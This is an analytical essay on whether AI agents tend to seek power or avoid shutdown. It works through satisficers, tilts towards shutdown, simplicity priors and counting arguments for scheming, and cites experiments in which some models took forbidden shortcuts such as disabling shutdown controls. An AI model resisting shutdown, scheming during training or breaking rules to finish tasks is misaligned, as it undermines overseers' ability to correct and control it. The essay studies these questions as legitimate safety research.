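An all-or-nothing goal also produces extreme attitudes to risk. An agent that can still satisfy every clause would accept no risk to gain more control, while one that can't has nothing to lose and would accept almost any risk for a chance of success. When an agent loses 20% of the variables, it can no longer satisfy at least 63% of the 1,000-clause goals. When it loses half, it can no longer satisfy only about 8% of the five-clause goals.

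Even an agent with nothing to lose doesn't need to regain control of every variable. When chance sets half the variables, it violates about 16 of the 1,000 clauses on average, and changing one variable in a violated clause would repair it. If the agent can choose which variables to regain, a few dozen may be enough.

Relaxing the goal slightly can remove the need for control. A completely random outcome violates 125 of the 1,000 clauses on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. An agent that needs only 85% of the clauses satisfied would therefore succeed about 99% of the time without controlling anything, while one that needs 90% would succeed only about 1% of the time.

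### Fetching the coffee

Modelling "fetch the coffee" as a goal with only five clauses makes it look too easy. Seven of the eight possible settings satisfy a clause, whereas coffee hardly ever reaches a desk by chance. A better model might be a list of ten variables that must each have one particular setting. The robot must be on, the door open, a clean cup available, and so on. If chance sets half of all the variables, all ten are right with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%.

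The robot needs to control ten variables and has no use for the other 990. One of the ten is whether the robot is on, so even this modest goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown until the coffee arrives, though not afterwards. If the goal were coffee every morning for ten years, that reason would last ten years, and there would be about 3,650 times as many conditions to meet.

The need for control also depends on how certain of success the robot wants to be. Suppose it already has a 99% chance of success, and complete control would make success certain. It should then accept at most a 1% risk of failing outright to get control. If taking control used no resources and carried no risk, a robot that maximised its chance of success would take it to gain the last percentage point, but a robot that considered 95% good enough would have no such reason.

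### Satisficers

One safety proposal is to ask an AI system for at least 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible. An agent that accepts any good-enough plan is called a satisficer. Turner argued that making an agent a satisficer doesn't remove its tendency to seek power, because most good-enough plans may still involve gaining power first.

Turner's satisficer picks uniformly at random from the available options whose expected utility exceeds some threshold. The earlier swapping proof works for this rule because swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being chosen, and because the agent is at least as likely to choose from a set of options as from any part of that set. Satisficers are therefore retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, and the earlier *n*-to-one result holds for them too.

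The five-clause goal shows that an agent can take control of variables it doesn't need. Suppose chance has set 500 of the 1,000 variables, and the agent can either leave them alone or take control of them. It can satisfy the goal without them 92% of the time. But a satisficer that picks at random from all the solutions will leave all 500 as they are with probability 1/2^500, or about one in 10^150, because nearly all the solutions change at least one of them.

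This result depends on how the satisficer chooses. If it starts from the present situation, considers the smallest changes first and stops at the first solution, it leaves the 500 variables alone whenever it can succeed without them. Turner's theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because swapping the values of outcomes needn't swap its choices. Turner draws a related distinction in Pac-Man, where a player who moves at random soon gets eaten, but one who picks a random *final state* and heads for it usually has to survive the first level. Turner also gives imitating human behaviour as an example of a procedure whose bias could avoid the tendency to seek power.

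A small penalty for each change would also separate the two cases. Suppose the agent maximises its goal's value, which is 1 or 0, minus 0.001 for each variable it changes out of the 500. If it can satisfy the goal without changing any of these variables, it leaves them alone. If it has the 1,000-clause goal and can satisfy it only by changing a few dozen variables, it loses about 0.03 and takes control anyway. Designers therefore need a much smaller penalty to discourage unnecessary control than to discourage control the agent needs.

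Designers might also undo a bias towards inaction by mistake. Turner considered an agent that draws its plans from a distribution its designers regard as safe. If the agent did nothing interesting, they would probably make it draw again until it did something interesting, so the agent would be safe only if the interesting plans were safe too.

One reader objected to the assumption that every shuffled version of a possible goal is also possible, noting that people usually specify natural goals, which tend to vary smoothly and depend on a few parameters. The reader expected the basic argument to survive for most such goals, but wasn't sure how far it would generalise. Turner replied that the post's list of limitations was meant to include this one.

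Goals written as lists of clauses are a clear example of the problem. With 1,000 variables, there are about 3 × 10^43 five-clause goals. The number of ways to shuffle one such goal's values among all the outcomes has about 10^300 digits, so practically none of the shuffled versions can be written as five clauses.

But the satisficer's behaviour in the example doesn't depend on all that shuffling. Exchanging true and false for a variable turns a list of five clauses into another list of five clauses. If the two lists are equally probable, then averaged over goals, the satisficer picks each combination of settings for the 500 variables with probability 1/2^500. The objection is right about the theorem's assumptions, but the conclusion can hold with a much smaller set of goals. The assumption that the satisficer chooses evenly among outcomes is more doubtful.

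### When the conditions aren't random

Random formulas are a poor guide to many practical ones. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues explain that researchers began studying random formulas partly because SAT solvers ran much faster in applications, such as hardware verification, than theoretical bounds suggested. They quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who observed that clauses with a single variable are "almost ubiquitous in practice", so a search often involves only dozens of choices instead of thousands or millions.

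In a random model, these single-variable clauses soon contradict each other. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues proved that a random 3-SAT formula with a density below 3.145 remains satisfiable with probability e^(−β²/4) in the limit when β√*n* single-variable clauses are added. With a million variables, this gives a probability of 78% for 1,000 such clauses and 37% for 2,000. The three-variable clauses don't affect this limit. Someone who wants a working circuit wouldn't normally write contradictory requirements, so a real list could contain far more single-variable clauses and still be satisfiable. Each one would also require a particular value for one variable, so the agent would have to control that variable or be lucky.

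Industrial formulas also tend to have a few variables that appear in many clauses, and communities of variables that mostly appear together. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* covers random formulas in which some variables are more frequent than others. When frequencies are uneven, it can matter far more which variables an agent loses. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 variables are hubs that fill half the places in the 1,000 clauses. If 100 of the ordinary variables get random values, the probability that no clause is already violated is 98%. If the 100 hubs get random values instead, that probability is under one in a million.

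Communities have a similar effect. Suppose the variables form ten groups of 100, and each group has 100 clauses that involve only its own variables. If chance sets ten variables in every group, the probability that no clause is already violated is about 91%, slightly higher than in the fully random case. If chance sets all the variables in one group, the probability is about one in 630,000, although the other 900 clauses are unaffected. An agent with this goal would need some control in every group, while an agent that cared about only one group could ignore the other nine.

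## How strong a tilt in the goals outweighs the number of options?

Most of the priors so far have given shutdown the same average value as any other outcome. An observer might have reason to expect otherwise, for instance because an AI system's designers rewarded it for letting people switch it off. A tilt is a systematic difference in average value between kinds of outcome. A prior with a tilt isn't exchangeable, so the number of options alone no longer determines what an agent will probably do. Whether the tilt outweighs the number of options depends mainly on the tail of the distribution of values.

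### The tilt that gives even odds

Suppose an agent that stays active can choose among *M* outcomes, whose values are independent draws from one distribution. The value of shutdown is another draw from the same distribution plus a fixed amount *t*. This *t* always favours shutdown, whereas the shared term that separated shutdown from all active outcomes in the earlier tree of correlated outcomes was equally likely to favour either side.

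The table gives the *t* at which half of all goals make shutdown best. The last column uses the number of image histories in the pixel example.

| Distribution of values | *M* = 1,000 | *M* = 1,000,000 | *M* = 10^196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 30 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 451 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 36 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^98 |

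The tilt *t* has to raise shutdown's value to about that of the best active outcome, so it grows at the same rate as the largest of *M* draws. For large *M*, *t* is about √(2 ln *M*) for normal values and ln *M* for exponential values, and it grows like √*M* for Pareto values. Uniform values can't exceed 1, so a tilt of 1 makes shutdown at least as good as every other outcome under every goal, however many options there are.

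With normal values, a tilt of only 30 standard deviations therefore offsets 10^196 options, though that is enormous by ordinary standards. With a tilt of two standard deviations, shutdown beats a particular active outcome for 92% of goals, but it beats all of a million active outcomes for only 0.3%. So showing that agents usually prefer shutdown to a particular alternative is weak evidence that they would choose it over everything else they could do.

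The trade-off is exact for the Gumbel distribution, which has nearly the same upper tail as the exponential. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2014), in *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, use this distribution because adding a constant to a Gumbel variable has a simple effect. An outcome with a tilt of *t* has the same distribution of values as the best of e^*t* untilted outcomes. Shutdown is therefore best with probability e^*t*/(*M* + e^*t*), and each additional unit of tilt multiplies the number of options that the tilt can offset by about 2.7.

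The number of options and the tilt can also grow together. In the pixel example, each further time step multiplies the surviving agent's histories by 10,000. Suppose each step also adds *c* to the average advantage of shutdown, while the random part of each history's value keeps the same spread:

- With exponential values, each step raises the required tilt by ln 10,000, or 9.2. In long episodes, shutdown usually wins if *c* is above 9.2 and usually loses if it is below.
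- With normal values, the required tilt after *k* steps is about 4.3√*k*, so any positive *c* is eventually enough. If *c* is 0.1, this takes about 1,800 steps.
- With Pareto values, each step multiplies the required tilt by 100, so no fixed *c* can keep up.

Predicting the agent's choice requires knowing the tail of the distribution over goals, as well as how much the goals lean towards shutdown and how many options the agent has.

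### One favoured configuration

Physicists have studied the normal case as a random energy model with one favoured configuration. In *Error threshold in optimal coding, numerical criteria and classes of universalities for complexity*, Saakian gives each of 2^*N* configurations a normal value with variance *N*/2 and adds *J*₀*N* to one of them. In a large system at low temperature, the favoured configuration wins if *J*₀ is above √(ln 2), about 0.83, and loses if it is below. This threshold equals √(2 ln *M*) standard deviations, where *M* = 2^*N* is the number of configurations. According to *The random energy model in a magnetic field and joint source-channel coding* (2008), a typical draw contains no configurations beyond that level.

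The problem also arises in communication over a noisy channel. The favoured configuration corresponds to the message that was sent, and the others correspond to wrong messages that might look more plausible because of noise. The receiver can recover the sent message only if the signal is strong enough to make it look more plausible than the most plausible of exponentially many wrong ones.

At the threshold, the favoured configuration wins half the time. Saakian's formula implies that its chance of winning rises from 8% to 92% as the tilt increases by 2.8 standard deviations, whatever the size of the system. With 100 two-valued features, the threshold is about 12 standard deviations, so this uncertain range is nearly a quarter of the threshold. With 10,000 features, the threshold is about 118 standard deviations, and the uncertain range is about 2% of it.

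The imperfect agent described earlier, which chooses less reliably at lower β, needs a larger tilt than an agent that always picks the best outcome. With a million active outcomes and standard normal values, even odds of shutdown require a tilt of about 6.1 at β = 3 and about 14.3 at β = 1, compared with 4.9 for the agent that always picks the best. The less reliable agent can end up in any of a huge number of mediocre outcomes, and their combined probability exceeds that of shutdown unless shutdown is far better than all of them. In this model, therefore, making an agent worse at optimising would not make it more likely to accept shutdown.

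### A slope towards a reference outcome

A goal may also favour outcomes *similar* to some special one, such as the world as its designers left it. The Rough Mount Fuji model describes this kind of tilt. Neidhart and colleagues define the value of a configuration σ as

*V*(σ) = −*c* × *d*(σ, σ\*) + η(σ),

where σ\* is a reference configuration, *d* is the number of features on which the two differ, *c* is the slope, and the η are independent random values, or noise. With no slope, this is the House of Cards model. With a steep enough slope, the landscape is a smooth mountain like the volcano it takes its name from. *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2012) describes it as a random energy model with a field that favours one setting of each feature.

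With Gumbel noise, each feature of the best outcome differs from the reference with probability 1/(1 + e^*c*), independently of the other features. The tail matters again for other kinds of noise. With 100 features, *c* = 1 and the same distributions as before, the best outcome differs from the reference by these amounts:

| Noise | Features that differ, on average |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 |
| Normal | about 2 |
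| Exponential or Gumbel | 27 |
| Pareto | 50 |

With Pareto noise, the slope has practically no effect: the best outcome differs from the reference in about half the features, as it would without a slope. For bounded noise, Neidhart and colleagues found that even a slope that shrinks exponentially with the number of features can pull the best outcome close to the reference. With uniform noise, for example, a slope of 0.001 per feature leaves the best outcome exactly two features away from the reference nearly nine times out of ten.

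A tilt towards the reference outcome can reduce how much control an agent needs to reach its favourite outcome. Suppose an agent can change at most 30 of the reference's 100 features, which lets it reach only 0.004% of all outcomes. Without a tilt, it can reach its favourite outcome for 0.004% of goals. With Gumbel noise and a tilt of *c* = 1, it can do so for 79% of goals. Full control would multiply the agent's options by about 25,000, but most such agents would gain nothing from it. The exact reference outcome is still the favourite for only about one goal in 4 × 10^13, so a tilt can keep agents near a safe state without making that exact state their favourite.

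These figures assume that the agent finds the best outcome it can reach. An agent that makes one improvement at a time may get stuck at a local optimum and never benefit from the slope. With uniform noise and 100 features, a slope equal to half the noise's range reduces the expected number of local optima from 1.3 × 10^28 to 6 × 10^15. With Gumbel noise, a slope equally steep in standard deviations leaves 2.7 × 10^27. Neidhart and colleagues showed that if the noise has a tail heavier than exponential, the slope has no effect on the number of local optima once there are enough features.

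Park, Szendro and colleagues (2014), in *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes*, calculated how far such an agent gets if it starts at the configuration that differs from the reference in every feature and takes improvements at random. With *L* features, the results are:

- If the noise has a tail heavier than exponential, the agent stops after a number of steps proportional to ln *L*, however steep the slope is.
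- If the tail is thinner than exponential, any positive slope makes the number of steps proportional to *L*.
- If the noise is exponential, there is a sharp transition where the slope equals the mean of the noise. Below it the walk is short, and above it the walk is long.

Agents that always take the largest improvement depend on the tail in much the same way, according to *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* (2015).

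An agent that plans and one that climbs can therefore reach very different outcomes under the same goals. With a million features, exponential noise with mean 1 and a slope of 0.9, the best outcome agrees with the reference on about 71% of the features. A climber that starts out disagreeing with the reference on every feature makes on the order of 140 changes before stopping, and still disagrees on nearly all of them. Pahujani and Krug report a proof that, in large landscapes with any positive slope, a path of improvements leading to the reference almost certainly exists, but an agent that picks improvements at random is unlikely to find it.

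The tail also affects estimates of a slope from observations. Neidhart and colleagues analysed an experiment on a virus in which nine further mutations were beneficial after a first beneficial one. If fitness values were independent, at most about three would have been expected. A slope can explain the difference, but its estimated size depends heavily on the noise's tail. With the tail the experimenters had estimated, the slope is between 0.7 and 1.7 standard deviations per mutation. If the noise had a much harder upper limit, a very small slope would be enough to explain the result. Someone estimating a tilt from an AI system's choices would face the same problem, with less opportunity to measure the tail separately.

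### Simplicity priors

A simplicity prior gives every goal a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the goal, so each additional bit halves the weight. The prior isn't exchangeable, because shuffling the values of a simple goal usually produces one that needs a much longer program. The prior might therefore seem to favour harmless goals, if those are the simple ones.

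Turner argued that simplicity priors still leave power-seeking goals a non-negligible share of the probability. He starts with a program for a goal that makes shutdown best, then adds code that searches for a way of swapping outcomes that satisfies the power-seeking theorem and applies the swap. The new program computes a power-seeking goal and is *c* bits longer. Different shutdown goals give different power-seeking goals, so the power-seeking goals have at least 2^(−*c*) times the total weight of the shutdown goals.

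If *c* were 15, the ratio would be at least 1 in 33,000. Turner called this bound weak and expected the true ratio to be much larger, because there are many swaps and other ways to write programs for power-seeking goals. Turner also acknowledged that the result depends on the programming language, because some languages allow especially short programs for shutdown goals.

The original argument treated *c* as the same for every environment, but a later correction in the comments explained that it varies. The added code needs a description of the environment to search for a suitable swap, and the length of that description counts towards *c*. The bound therefore gets weaker as the environment gets more complex.

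Shah made a stronger claim in a discussion of the pixel example. For every goal that doesn't seek power, Shah suggested, there are *N* shuffled versions that do, each with a description only slightly longer. If so, the counting argument would survive almost unchanged. A critic replied that a program for one particular shuffled version also has to specify *which* version it is. That takes about log₂ *N* bits, so if the original goal has weight *w*, the *N* versions together have weight

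*N* × *w* × 2^(−(log₂ *N* + *c*)) = *w* × 2^(−*c*).

Specifying one of 10^196 shuffled versions takes 651 bits, so the *N* cancels and the bound is the same as for a single version. Shah then suggested that power-seeking would at worst be slightly less probable than the alternative. The critic objected that *c* has to cover the whole environment and would be well over 100 bits even in a simple case, which makes 2^(−*c*) smaller than 1 in 10^30. Shah retracted the original claim.

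The critic was right about the proof, but this doesn't show that power-seeking is unlikely under a simplicity prior. A lower bound of 1 in 10^30 is compatible with a true share of 99%. The argument counts only power-seeking goals that someone could make by altering a shutdown goal, but many power-seeking goals have short descriptions of their own. For example, "Make as many pixels black as possible" is much shorter than a description of a shutdown goal plus instructions for turning it into a different goal.

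A similar argument puts an upper limit on the probability of power-seeking. A program can take any goal, find its highest-valued outcome, and swap that outcome's value with the value of shutdown. This turns every program for a power-seeking goal into a program for a shutdown goal that is longer by a fixed number of bits. If that number is 100, shutdown goals have at least about 10^-30 times the weight of power-seeking goals, whereas an exchangeable prior would give them only 10^-196 times the weight. A simplicity prior rules out the most extreme odds in both directions but leaves a vast range between them.

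Within that range, the number of easily described outcomes on each side matters more than the total number. Consider goals that give one outcome the value 1 and all others 0. If a program can specify shutdown in *b* fewer bits than a typical surviving history, that saving offsets 2^*b* such histories. A saving of 651 bits offsets all 10^196. This is the same trade-off as with Gumbel values, measured in bits. But some surviving histories are also easy to describe, such as the one that ends with an all-black screen. If fifty of them have descriptions as short as that of shutdown, they alone make the odds fifty to one in favour of survival.

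A simplicity prior has a similar effect on search. The computer scientists Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2014 that the no-free-lunch result fails under such a prior, so some search methods do better than others on average. They also proved limits on this advantage. Goals with a single valuable outcome show why the advantage is limited. With *N* outcomes there are *N* such goals, and each takes at most about log₂ *N* bits plus a constant to describe, so together they keep a fixed share of the prior even as *N* grows. Part of that share is spread evenly over the *N* goals, and for that part no search method finds the valuable outcome faster than chance.

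For AI safety, comparing power-seeking goals with goals that people would endorse may be more useful than comparing them with goals that favour shutdown. One commenter on Turner's argument suggested that the simplest goal of all is probably at least 20 bits shorter than the simplest goal people would endorse. If making it power-seeking adds 15 bits, it is still 5 bits shorter than the endorsed goal and has 32 times the weight. Turner found the conclusion plausible but pointed out that the simplest goal probably values everything equally, so swapping values wouldn't change it. The comparison has to start from the simplest goal that prefers something, and it has to use a realistic *c*. If the swap adds several hundred bits, the argument works only if the endorsed goal is longer than the starting goal by more than that. Human values may well be that complicated, but nobody has measured either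 length.

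## What is known about the goals that training produces, and does it justify any prior?

The usual reason for giving every shuffled version of a goal the same weight is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Using it requires first choosing a list of possibilities, and different lists can give different answers. The standard example is Joseph Bertrand's chord paradox, published in 1889. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

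Indifference doesn't pick out a single prior over goals, just as it doesn't pick out a single way to draw a random chord in Bertrand's paradox. An exchangeable prior over observation histories makes most agents avoid shutdown, while one over action histories doesn't. Someone who could see how the chords were drawn would have no paradox to solve. The goals of AI systems also come from a physical process, so facts about training might justify a prior where indifference can't.

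### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set it out, the argument is that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things equal, training should produce one.

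Their parody has the same form. A network that handles new data correctly has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can do anything on the rest. By this reasoning, there are "more" memorisers, so training should produce one. For a network learning to add two four-digit numbers, there are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. A function drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit 992 training examples would answer each remaining question correctly with probability 1/19,999, and only about one such function in 10^185,000,000 would get more than half of them right. Yet real networks trained on this problem do generalise to new sums.

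Training tends to produce networks that generalize well, even though networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

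The parody is a no-free-lunch argument, and it refutes a uniform distribution over functions about as thoroughly as an experiment can. It doesn't show which goals networks acquire. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which requires positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

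Carlsmith replied that he gives more weight to a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a reason to think training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial probability. He compared this to guessing where a man named Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take the Chinese restaurants seriously. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much.

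The parody is stronger than the comparison suggests, because the same training process determines both how a network handles new sums and what it pursues in new situations. But Carlsmith is right that a model can generalise well and still scheme. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so a preference for consistent functions needn't make scheming less likely. He also accepts that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

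### Counting networks instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, and said that his own arguments count the parameter settings that produce them. The two ways of counting give very different results even for a tiny network. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 networks. Two of the 16 possible functions (12.5%) ignore their inputs, but 16 of the 27 networks (59%) compute one of these two. Eleven other functions come from one network each, and no network computes the remaining three.

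An even distribution over parameters can therefore produce a very uneven distribution over functions. In this example it favours the simplest functions, much as a simplicity prior does. Counting parameters doesn't predict that networks will memorise, so the parody doesn't refute that method.

Counting arguments over parameter space don't yet predict schemers. Turner, who by then had turned against counting arguments, objected that such an argument would need an estimate of how much of the space leads to scheming, and said that Hubinger himself agreed that researchers don't understand the space well enough. Even a large share wouldn't show that training produces schemers, because training does more than sample from the space. Evolution, for comparison, produces animals with legs, even though a participant in a 2026 discussion pointed out that most genomes that could build an animal as clever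 as a mouse would probably build one without them.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that future systems will have a separate component that stores a goal for the rest of the system to serve. They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for *N* operation plans and carries out the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Calling "avoid lawsuits" the planner's goal would be misleading, since its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to write. If the language model writes a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers once in a billion attempts and *N* is 1,000, the planner will consider such a plan about once in a million uses, however highly the classifier would rate it. A prior over goals therefore predicts little about such a system without a distribution over the plans its language model writes.

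### Does training leave goals random?

Samin (2025), in *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, argues that training itself makes goals arbitrary. Whatever its long-term goal, a sufficiently capable system that knows it is in training will try to get as much reward as possible, because training will otherwise change it. Its reward then depends on its abilities, not its goal. Training adjusts parameters to increase reward, so it exerts no pressure on the parameters that specify the goal.

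But a goal under no pressure would stay as it is. If earlier training had taught the system to value people's welfare, nothing in this step makes it equally likely to value their suffering. Samin answers that further training will replace the system's whole way of thinking with a better one, which will store some other goal elsewhere. This could make the final goal hard to predict, but it doesn't make all goals equally likely. Samin allows in a footnote that training might favour goals with short descriptions. "Random" here means that developers don't control the result, which is a weaker claim than exchangeability. If Samin is right, developers can't rely on a tilt they train in early, but another tilt could replace it.

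### Could an agent easily have had the shuffled values?

The orbit theorems would matter in practice if an agent with harmless values could easily have ended up with a shuffled version of them. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of the theorems, but finds it implausible for intelligent agents. In his example, an agent in the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and the three states it only passes through at 0. These values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them, or 19%.

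Thorstad accepts that most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown, but denies that the agent was therefore lucky. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways of assigning these values to the four acts make a crime the best choice. But he argues that he couldn't easily have had such values, and that adding more crimes to the list does little to change that.

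One can test the claim by replacing the shuffling with errors. Suppose an agent learns Thorstad's values, but each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50. Robbery then beats helping for about 8% of agents, and the possibility of blackmail or murder raises the share who prefer some crime by at most two percentage points, so his claim holds in this case. But if there are 1,000 different crimes, each worth −100 on average and each with its own error, helping is best for only about one agent in eight. If all the crimes share the same error, such as a single misunderstanding about harm, helping remains best for 92% of agents however many crimes there are.

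Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on errors being correlated. Human moral errors probably are, since someone who understands why robbery is wrong will usually also understand why blackmail is wrong. Whether a trained network's errors are correlated too is an empirical question, and the number of shuffled versions is not evidence either way.

One commenter on Gallow's draft proposed replacing even-handed priors with the distribution over goals that actual training procedures induce, calling it the only non-arbitrary one. This is the right distribution for predicting what AI systems will do, but it is hard to use. It depends on the network, the data, the reward and the developers' decisions about which systems to release. To sample it for even a single procedure, a developer would have to repeat the training many times with different random starting points, and would still have to work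 out what goals the resulting networks had.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only "training-compatible" goals, which are those for which everything the agent does in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

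Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more states it has never visited. They reason that the agent's past behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards in these states, so every way of shuffling those rewards gives another training-compatible goal. This is correct only if the agent couldn't have reached the new states by acting differently in training. If it could have, its staying on its usual path is evidence that those states weren't much better.

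The rest of the proof extends the earlier swapping argument. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. The argument applies to any such state whose expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, exceeds one. For example, it applies to a state that the agent first reaches on the tenth step and can then stay in forever if the discount rate γ is above about 0.825. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward of one of these states makes the agent avoid shutdown. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in the new situation.

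They list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- γ is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The model's ban on negative rewards biases the result against shutdown, and the ban isn't based on any fact about training. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one state in which the agent stays forever, and γ is 0.99. The agent then receives that state's reward the equivalent of 100 times. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for only 0.5% of goals, whereas the theorem by itself guarantees only that it is best for no more than half. If rewards are instead uniform between −1 and 1, shutdown is best for exactly half of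 goals.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) focuses on the random choice among compatible goals. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. If past experience did not constrain behaviour in new cases, that person would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. He argues that trained networks recognise theft and danger in unfamiliar forms, and could likewise recognise a new kind of shutdown request.

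An example with a correlated prior shows how much generalisation matters. Let values be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose training has shown that complying with a familiar shutdown request is worth 3. A new request has a correlation of 0.9 with the familiar one, and the agent has 1,000 alternatives unlike anything it has met. Complying is then best for about 16% of the goals that fit the training, compared with 0.1% if the two requests are uncorrelated. Avoiding shutdown is still best for most goals in this case, but complying would be best for a larger share if the agent had also learned that most ways of disobeying are bad.

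CoinRun gives some evidence about which of the compatible goals training produces. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek the coin, as intended. An enormous number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels, so an even draw from the compatible goals would almost never have picked the intended one.

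Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information developers would have to convey for a perfect optimiser to be safe. In their first theorem, the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another, and the developers must convey at least *D*/*p* bits. A fully informed agent could bring about each outcome with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and *p* is the highest of these probabilities. *D* measures how far the required value exceeds what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

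If *p* is one in a million, the required value is 0.5, and an unrelated goal achieves about 0.01, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, which makes safe outcomes extremely rare. Their second theorem allows clusters of outcomes with identical values. They argue that the requirement stays about as large, assuming that all the outcomes in a cluster are achievable in exactly the same circumstances. That assumption seems too strong, because curing a patient on Monday and curing the patient on Tuesday are about equally good, and an agent will often be able to do only one of them.

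### Turner's reassessment

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, not experimental. Their result replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with an assumption about which goals they learn. Turner has deeper doubts and, after the 2023 note on the scaling theorem, expressed regret in an essay for thousands of hours spent "proving power-seeking theorems".

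The main reason is Turner's argument that, in modern reinforcement learning, reward controls how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did. A network can become very good at earning reward without having reward, or anything like a reward function, as its goal. If so, the set of reward functions developers might write down isn't the set of goals systems might have, and we can learn little about those goals by counting reward functions.

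Turner still sees dangers from AI, including that people will build agents out of language models and instruct them to carry out large projects. Much of such an agent's goal would come from the user, so the relevant prior has to cover what people ask for as well as the goals that training produces.

### What experiments on language models have found

Recent experiments bear on four properties of the prior: its scope (what goals assign values to), its correlation, its tilt and its tail.

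In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a normally distributed utility and predicts each choice from the difference between the two utilities. Larger language models had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better. These results are evidence about the scope of models' goals, because they support describing large models as having utilities over states of the world.

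Coherent preferences aren't evidence for or against exchangeability, because shuffling the outcomes in a coherent ranking leaves it just as coherent. A better test would compare models trained by different developers. Under an exchangeable prior, two such models' utilities for the same outcomes would be uncorrelated on average, so consistent agreement among many models would show that training favors some outcomes over others. Models trained on much the same text might well agree.

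Stated preferences may not predict actions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks on a simulated computer system. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut down a training run. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

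Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, or 17% of their runs, compared with 2% for the other eight models. The environments were identical, so the difference must come from the models' inclinations or abilities rather than the number of available options.

Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs, as one would expect if models take such shortcuts partly because they are useful. But even then, most runs didn't include the shortcut, which suggests that models tend to follow the rules. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is weak evidence against a heavy tail. An agent that sometimes values success enormously should break more rules when more is at stake, but telling a model that the stakes are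 high doesn't give it an actual chance to gain a great deal.

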